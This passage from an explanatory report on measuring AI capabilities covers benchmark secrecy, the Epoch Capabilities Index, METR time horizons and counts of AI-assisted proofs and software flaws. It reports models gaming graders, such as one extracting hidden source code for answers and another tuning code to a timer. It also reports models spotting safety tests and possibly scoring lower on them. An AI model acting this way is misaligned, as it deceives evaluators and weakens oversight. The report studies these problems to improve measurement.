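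That description was too generous. Epoch AI wrote in a fuller account that it was still finalising the holdout, so the set couldn't have verified the December score. OpenAI would also receive the statements of all 50 holdout problems, but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions gives some protection, because working out 50 research-level answers takes effort, but a company with the statements could still train its models on similar problems. OpenAI had promised not to train on FrontierMath, and none of this shows that it broke that promise, but rival developers had no comparable access.

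In June 2026 Epoch AI announced that 42% of the FrontierMath problems contained errors. It corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The error rate was about the same in the main set (128 of 300) as in the hardest tier (19 of 50). A wrong answer key marks correct solutions as failures, and fixing the errors raised scores. Rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version therefore ranked models reasonably well but understated how much of the mathematics they could do. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the problems.

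### Meta's special version of Llama 4 Maverick

Secret questions don't help if a company submits a different model from the one it releases. LM Arena, a popular ranking site, doesn't use a fixed set of questions. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the contests between them.

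When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked it second on the site. The announcement described the entry as an "experimental chat version", and a note said that Meta had optimised it for conversation. The Maverick that people could download was a different model. Users soon noticed that the arena version wrote longer, chattier answers with a lot of emoji.

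LM Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could see what voters had preferred, and said it was changing its rules to make rankings fair and reproducible. It also added the downloadable version of Maverick to the site, where it entered at about 32nd place. Meta said it experimented with many custom variants, and its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test sets.

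Shivalika Singh and colleagues then reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. LM Arena disputed parts of the paper. Private testing can inflate a rating even if no variant is better than the others. If 27 equally good models are each rated with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after release would remove that error, but not the advantage of a version built to please voters. To detect that advantage, an evaluator has to test the model customers get, as LM Arena eventually did.

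### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined several of these protections when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and published the results in May 2026. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit a conclusion. It ran the model on rented cloud machines, which kept the questions from the developer. To check its setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score. It also gave all the models the same tools and token budgets, such as one million tokens per task, weighted by token type, on two of the agentic tests.

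Two of the nine benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set of visual puzzles and CAISI's unpublished PortBench, were held out. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

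| Benchmark | Held out? | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | DeepSeek minus Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 78 | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Yes | 79 | 63 | 46 | −17 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 71 | 46 | 32 | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | No | 81 | 79 | 74 | −5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | No | 96 | 91 | 90 | −1 |
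| FrontierScience (science) | No | 79 | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | No | 100 | 92 | 97 | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96 | 95 | 96 | +1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 99 | 94 | 96 | +2 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by about 16 points on the held-out tests but was slightly ahead on average across the last six tests in the table. Much of this pattern probably arises because several of the public tests have become too easy to distinguish strong models, though contamination could also contribute. DeepSeek trailed by nearly as much on the hacking test, which wasn't held out. PortBench also separates the American models much more than SWE-bench does. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 18 points on PortBench and by 2 on SWE-bench. The table doesn't establish contamination, which would require comparing results on old and new questions of the same kind.

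The eight-month figure also depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It gave each of five subjects equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together counted for as much as ARC-AGI-2 alone. The three tests with the largest gaps carried half the total weight. CAISI may well be right that these tests are more informative, but an evaluator who cared mostly about science and mathematics would have found a much smaller lag. CAISI is also an American agency comparing American models with a Chinese one, and others can't check the PortBench scores until it publishes the test.

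### Models that exploit the scoring

A model can also raise its score by exploiting a weakness in the test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to make some code run faster. The grader timed only one function. Fable did an unusual amount of the work outside that function and tailored its solution to the examples in the test. Someone who saw only the score would mistake this for skill at speeding up code. Evaluators can catch such tricks by reading the record of the model's actions, running its code on new examples, and timing the whole program.

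A score can also mislead when no one is cheating. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic checks. METR adds that more human feedback or better prompting might have improved the code, so the finding doesn't show a fixed limit on what the agents can do.

### Models that recognise a test

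Researchers often look for cheating with a honeypot, a task that deliberately offers a tempting shortcut. This works less well if the model notices that it is being tested. In one of peralice's honeypots, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line saying the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

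In November 2026 METR published a broader study, *Measuring alignment eval tells*, by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor. They used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a honeypot. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also spot tests.

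Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents in a simulated workplace had to balance honesty, confidentiality and finishing their tasks. The agents representing two of the employees suspected a test in 41 of 140 cases, and those that did were neither more nor less deceptive than the rest. Anthropic's figures suggest that awareness matters more often for its latest models. Its reviewers used tools that read a model's internal activity and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavioural audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little idea of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

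The METR result is less worrying for ordinary capability tests, such as mathematics or coding, because a model that recognises one has no obvious reason to do badly on it, and companies train their models to do well on such tasks. Scores are most at risk on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon, where a low score may make the model easier to release. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) cite results in which models did worse on tests that seemed to be about safety than on tests that seemed to be about capability. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, since a model can hide an ability but can't easily fake one on a well-built test.

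More realistic tests can help keep models from recognizing that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulation of a research assistant's work inside an AI company, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that four models did little better than chance at telling it from real use. Those models are older than Fable 5.2, so the result may not hold for newer ones. Companies can also monitor how their models behave in actual use, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists alongside its tests, but outsiders rarely have the records to do this.

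### What secrecy costs

FrontierMath's errors went uncorrected for about 19 months after its launch. Very few people could have found them, because only a handful of the problems were public. FutureHouse, by contrast, could check the public questions of Humanity's Last Exam and report the faulty ones within months. A secret test also gives its owner a lot of power, because outsiders have to trust the owner that the questions are fair and the answers correct.

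Replacing the questions regularly, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, limits contamination but makes it harder to follow progress over time. A rise in scores from 60% to 70% might mean that the models improved or that the questions got easier. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) therefore argues that evaluators need to link each new version to the old one, which they can do by running the same models on both.

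Secrecy is still worth the drawbacks for tests that influence large decisions, provided that someone other than the owner and the tested companies can inspect the questions. A good arrangement would be to publish a representative sample, let a second evaluator audit the rest, and release the whole set once the test is retired. The owner could also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and answers at the start, so that anyone could check the full set on release and confirm that nobody had altered it after seeing the results.

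## Combining many tests into one scale of capability

Costa's proposal, running the same models on an old and a new version of a test, also works for tests that share nothing but the models run on them. Epoch AI applies the idea to dozens of benchmarks to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale for models released years apart. METR's time horizon also gives each model one number, but it measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans.

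Researchers need such scales because a single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, points out that the first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score very high on WinoGrande, an older and easier test of common sense. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites an audit by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong models. With the provider adapter, ARC-AGI-3 became saturated about six months after its launch.

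### Linking tests through shared models

The ECI borrows from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A steeper slope means that scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrower range of capability. Rearranging the formula turns a score p into a distance on the scale: C − D = ln(p/(1 − p))/α.

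Suppose model X has taken only an easy test, model Z only a hard one, and model Y both. Both tests have a slope of 0.1, and the easy test's difficulty is set at 100.

| Model | Easy test (difficulty 100) | Hard test (difficulty 130) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not taken; formula predicts 5% | 100 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 120 |
| Z | Not taken; formula predicts 98% | 73% | 140 |

X scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability is also 100. Y scored 88% on the same test, which puts it about 20 points higher, at 120, because ln(0.88/0.12)/0.1 is 19.9. Y scored only 27% on the hard test, which places that test about 10 points above Y, at 130. Z scored 73% on the hard test, which puts it 10 points above the test, at 140. Z is therefore 40 points ahead of X, although the two never took the same test.

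The comparison depends heavily on Y. If a faulty harness had lowered Y's score on the hard test from 50% to 27%, the hard test's true difficulty would be 120 and Z's lead over X would shrink to 30. The real index reduces this risk by using many models to link the tests. The original version combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out any model with three or fewer results. A program adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores matched the actual ones as closely as possible.

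The scores alone can't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is. Doubling every distance and halving every slope would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the published scale by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. A point is one-twentieth of the distance between those two models. Because the scale's starting point is arbitrary, a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130.

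### The record of 174

In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Recent progress has been faster: Fable 5.2 came out 15 months after GPT-5 and scored 24 points higher, which is about 19 points a year.

Small differences in score between models mean little. In an Epoch AI table that runs to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval for the original GPT-4 ran from 114.6 to 132.7, a width of about 18 points, which is more than a year's progress at the usual rate. Scores can also change after publication, because each new fit uses all the results together.

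The choice of tests affects the ranking too. Jaeho Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 on mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. An index with more software tests could have put Fable 5.1 first.

There is also little evidence about how hard newer benchmarks are, because few models do well on them at first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the fit probably overestimates their difficulty. The index is not limited by the ceiling of any one test, but it still needs some tests that are hard for the best models.

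### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The second version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, typically with about four attempts per task. It averages the successful times using the geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. Next, an AI agent tries each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as

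ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. The 50% horizon is the time at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂(t) = a/b. If a is 4, b is 0.5 and t is in minutes, log₂(t) is 8 and the horizon is 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of only about 37 minutes. A model with a four-hour horizon therefore isn't reliable on four-hour tasks.

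A model may reliably complete some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

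Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons on software tasks doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. Growth has since been faster. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
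|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 hours to over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (new tasks) | November 2026 | about a work week |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers.

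### When models outgrow the tasks

The shortage of hard tasks that made the estimate for Opus 4.6 imprecise also affected the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which had a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR published it with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR (2026) had a different difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures (its usual rule), more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it excluded them. The last estimate had an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours because excluding those attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR didn't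 consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

METR updated the tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results, and its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but most of their human times are estimates rather than measurements. Paying several experts to spend weeks on every task would be slow and expensive.

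The update also included work that a program can't easily mark. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, Faisal reports, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. With so few tasks of this kind, METR can't say much about how fast models are improving at them.

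### How much the human times matter

METR treats each human time as exact, although some rest on only a few attempts. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the times in the 228-task version came from an expert rather than from valid timed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another. A 10-hour horizon could then be anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

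Two known biases affect METR's task times in opposite directions. METR leaves failed human attempts out of the average, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert doing similar work in an ordinary job, because its contractors start without knowing the project. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that can't be tested with public data.

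Critics also object that many of the tasks have public solutions. Training on those solutions would inflate models' horizons, but it would distort the growth rate only if newer models benefited more than older ones or if it helped more with tasks of some lengths than others. METR keeps some tasks private and, when it tests open models through outside hosts, uses only hosts that don't retain the data. Fitting the public and private tasks separately would show how much the public solutions affect the results.

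So the growth rate on these software tasks is better established than any one model's horizon. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon equals a little over four months of progress. An error that size matters a lot for deciding whether a model can do a given job, but less for projecting the trend two years ahead.

### What an hour or a point measures

Hours are easier to interpret than ECI points, but equal jumps in human time don't always represent equal jumps in difficulty for AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and found that it predicted results on held-out tasks better. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much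 easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

The ECI's units also depend on an assumed S-shaped curve that converts scores into distances between models. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but space them differently, so test scores alone don't establish that a rise from 130 to 140 is as big an advance as one from 160 to 170.

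The choice of units affects how fast progress appears. On the original scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year along a roughly straight line. Converted into time horizons with the paper's formula, the same progress is a 7.6-fold increase each year, or a doubling about every four months. Changes in the growth rate are harder to attribute to the units, and Epoch AI found that progress sped up on both scales in 2024.

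The conversion formula fits well. ECI-style scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Part of this agreement is unavoidable, since any two measures that rise over time will correlate. The formula, fitted in 2025, also holds up reasonably well on a later model. With GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166, it predicts a horizon of about 36 hours, close to the work week that METR found on its new tasks. The prediction is sensitive to small changes in the index, however. Epoch AI later raised the score to 169, which would give 57 hours.

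### One capability or several

Giving a model a single number makes sense only if models that are good at one kind of test tend to be good at others. Zhu examined whether they do in August 2026, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where one organisation runs every model with the same harness. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one effort setting. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

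Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Some of this reflects newer models being better at everything. When Zhu removed each benchmark's trend over time, the share fell to 59.6%. That adjustment also removes real progress, so it doesn't show that the first figure was wrong. Both percentages come from a version with three factors, though the standard rules for choosing the number of factors led to only one. With a single factor, the share would be 100% by definition. The results support a strong common component, but not the claim that 60% or 75% of AI capability is general.

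Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require using tools, but they didn't form a separate factor. However, when Zhu hid one of these economic benchmarks and predicted its scores from the other 11, three factors did better than one. They reduced the error by only about 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. This improvement appeared with simple linear methods, which made the best predictions, but three factors did worse than one with methods based on decision trees. The linear methods also gained from extra factors when predicting the eight other benchmarks. A single score therefore probably misses something, but Zhu's results don't show that what it misses is specific to economic work.

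*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A buyer who needs a model to read images would be better off looking at the individual test than at the overall score.

Zhu's data can't show whether any of the benchmarks predict success in actual jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the organisation's standard for an employee. METR also warns against treating its horizons as a measure of job performance, partly because it compares models with people new to a project, such as freelancers. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model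 can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is enormous, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. Faisal reports that the horizons at an 80% success rate were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from the ECI and METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is a good reason not to apply benchmark horizons directly to office work, but it doesn't test METR's measurements, because the long horizons were extrapolations, the short ones came from the companies' own data, and the tasks were different.

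### What each scale needs from companies

The ECI combines results from Epoch AI's own tests with results from external sources. The external results often come from different harnesses, so the faults of published benchmarks can enter the index even though Epoch AI does the fitting. Google DeepMind paid for the work behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and two of its five authors worked there. But the code is public, so anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation or leave out results they don't trust.

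METR needs a company's permission to test unreleased models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a version with fewer safeguards and access to the model's raw reasoning, under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. When its own measurement proved unreliable, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models.

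METR depends on companies even more when it studies work inside them. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public time horizons need less cooperation, though they don't cover every important model. METR has limited staff and had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 when it last updated its list in May.

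A company can also use the public code to build its own capability index, with internal tests or a different mix of subjects. Jaeho Lee's breakdown suggests how much the choice of tests can matter. Even if a company used the same anchors of 130 and 150, its score wouldn't be comparable with Epoch AI's unless both indexes covered similar tests. Outsiders would need the list of tests and the individual scores to check the company's score.

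## Counting solved problems, software flaws and speed records

Every test described so far requires someone to run a model under known conditions. But if an AI system proves an open conjecture, finds a flaw in a widely used program or makes some code faster, outsiders can check the result without access to the model. They can also count such results each year to see whether the pace has changed.

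### How outsiders check a discovery

A program's maintainers confirm a software flaw by reproducing the failure and then repairing it. Someone confirms a speed record by timing the old and new programs on the same machine. Proofs used to be harder to confirm, because referees could spend months on a long one. Mathematicians now often write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A program checks all the steps, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a company or a machine wrote the proof.

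Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the claim in the announcement. Someone has to compare the two, but this can be quick. In October 2026 OpenAI released a 199-page proof of a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function involved, which leaves little room to rig the statement.

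That November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the full Riemann Hypothesis. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Nobody could read all of that, but a reader who trusts Lean's proof checker only has to understand the statement and its definitions.

### Failed attempts, money and human help

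A company can't fake a correct proof, but it can choose which problems to try and which successes to announce. In August 2026 OpenAI published what it called "a selection of ten results" from an unreleased model, as The Algorithmic Bridge quotes it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) understood the cost to be under $2,000 a problem, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

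In its next big release, on October 6, OpenAI published 372 results and disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The total number of problems is also known for two smaller efforts. The *Scientific Challenge Atlas*, from the University of Michigan institute MICDE, describes a project that tried 353 of Paul Erdős's open problems. Epoch AI keeps a list of open problems, each with a program built to check proposed solutions, and Understanding AI counted three of 50 solved by August.

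| Effort | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs of Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI's open problems, by August 2026 | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| OpenAI's October release, all results | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

These shares can't be used to rank the systems, because the problems differed in difficulty. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, and the fall to 9% doesn't mean its model got worse.

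Failed attempts also raise the cost of each result. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each October result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent nearly eleven times that per result, or about $1,100 to $11,000.

The amount of human help is harder to establish. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single AI agent had produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt, but it released the prompts for only ten. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's explanation that, for the August results, people worked with the model to turn its arguments into papers. Even when a prompt is generic, experts may have chosen suitable problems, trained the model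 for them or checked its answers. Willison notes that when Anthropic looked for cryptographic weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview in the summer of 2026, it spent $100,000 on tokens and told the model that it wanted "genuinely hard findings".

### METR's search for a change of pace

Counting everyone's discoveries avoids part of this problem. In August 2026 METR collected every public record of discoveries it could find, plotted each one over time and looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when it thought the effects of AI might start to show. It counted discoveries whether or not anyone had credited AI, so the totals include those by people who didn't acknowledge AI's help. AI agents gathered the data, and METR audited their work but warned that mistakes probably remained.

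The count of software flaws changed most sharply. The table's fourth column compares the 2026 pace, scaled up to a full year, with the 2025 total.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 to date | Pace relative to 2025 | Marked as AI-related in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (by August 5) | 11 times | 18 confirmed, 9 possible |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (by June 24) | 8 times | 15 |
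| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 (by August 4) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (by August 11) | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI clearly accounts for much of the increase in flaws found in OpenSSL. For Microsoft, only 1.3% of the flaws show any sign of AI, so the evidence for its role is the timing and Microsoft's own remarks about AI-assisted searching. Better models may not be the only cause. Companies have been spending heavily on looking for flaws, and a bigger search would find more even with the same tools.

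The security firm VulnCheck counted 10% more flaws being used by attackers in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of newly catalogued flaws rose by 45%. Many of the extra flaws may not matter much to attackers, because METR found that growth was generally slower among the more severe ones. But exploitation can be discovered long after the flaw itself, so the August figures couldn't rule out a later rise.

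METR found no clear acceleration in records for faster or more efficient programs. In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time on the same hardware. AI systems had contributed five improvements, but these made up a small share of total progress. Stockfish, a chess program, had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no acceleration, and only one small change to its code could be credited to language models. Gurobi, which solves integer programming problems such as scheduling, got 13% faster in one yearly release but only 0.6% faster in the latest, from 2025. Gurobi releases a major version once a year, so its record didn't yet cover 2026.

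Speed records need strict rules, too. In another contest, where entrants train an image classifier as quickly as possible, a system from the AI company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%. The organisers hadn't accepted a later AI-assisted claim of 1.828 seconds, and METR noted concerns that it exploited the rules.

These flat records could mean that AI is worse at optimising programs than at finding flaws, or that people spend less on optimisation. AI companies may also be keeping their best efficiency gains to themselves.

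In mathematics, METR thought an acceleration was likely but hard to measure. It checked five established lists of open problems and found three that people had solved with AI in 2026, one of them only half solved. The much longer list of Erdős problems showed a clearer rise in solutions, but its dates are unreliable. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier without the list's keeper knowing.

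Counting papers is a poor substitute for counting solved problems. METR found that monthly combinatorics submissions to a large preprint server nearly doubled, from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but a paper can contain an important theorem or almost nothing. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) examined about 70,000 papers and found no increase in theorems per paper. An AI review of 4,800 proofs also suggested that errors had, if anything, become more common in 2025. That data mostly predates the surge in AI-generated proofs, so it doesn't contradict later developments.

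### Thirty-two of the top 100

A better way to measure mathematical progress is to fix a list of problems and count how many get solved. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) did this with the 100 open problems that research papers mention most often. AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had resolved 32 in the previous six months. The earlier record was four in a whole year, and fewer than 32 were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025.

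An older estimate gives a similar baseline. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked notable conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that about half were resolved within 100 years of being proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about 0.35 of 100 open problems in six months. The Wikipedia sample has biases, since people may forget conjectures that were settled quickly, but no plausible correction would raise the estimate from 0.35 to 32.

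The list of problems has to be chosen before the results are known, because a large enough pool will contain some impressive successes. Suppose an AI system can solve 3% of 10,000 open problems. Its owner can announce 300 solutions and draw attention to the most famous. Someone who picked 100 of the problems at random beforehand would expect about three solutions, which gives a much better idea of how often the system succeeds.

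Ranking problems by mentions prevents AI companies from choosing the problems. But a solution prompts a burst of new papers about the problem, so a ranking that includes those papers will favour recently solved problems. Mentions also measure fame rather than difficulty. Companies have good reason to spend more on famous problems, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its partial Riemann result didn't come from its standard procedure. AI may therefore have solved a much smaller share of obscure problems than the 32% it solved here.

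The website ProofAtlas uses a different ranking, *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), in which language models compare pairs of problems by importance. Leech and colleagues counted 90 of the 500 problems as addressed by OpenAI's October release. This ranking is less independent of the companies because their own models help rank the problems, with OpenAI's and Anthropic's given the most weight. Mentions in papers are a cruder measure of importance but don't rely on the companies' models.

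Counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release. A large share might have suggested a narrow skill, because a counterexample to a conjecture can be easier to find by brute search than a general proof.

### Which August conclusions no longer hold

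METR's cautious view of mathematics is out of date. When METR published it, only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been solved, and AI had solved none of the problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The December count also supplies much of what METR lacked, a long list with a historical baseline.

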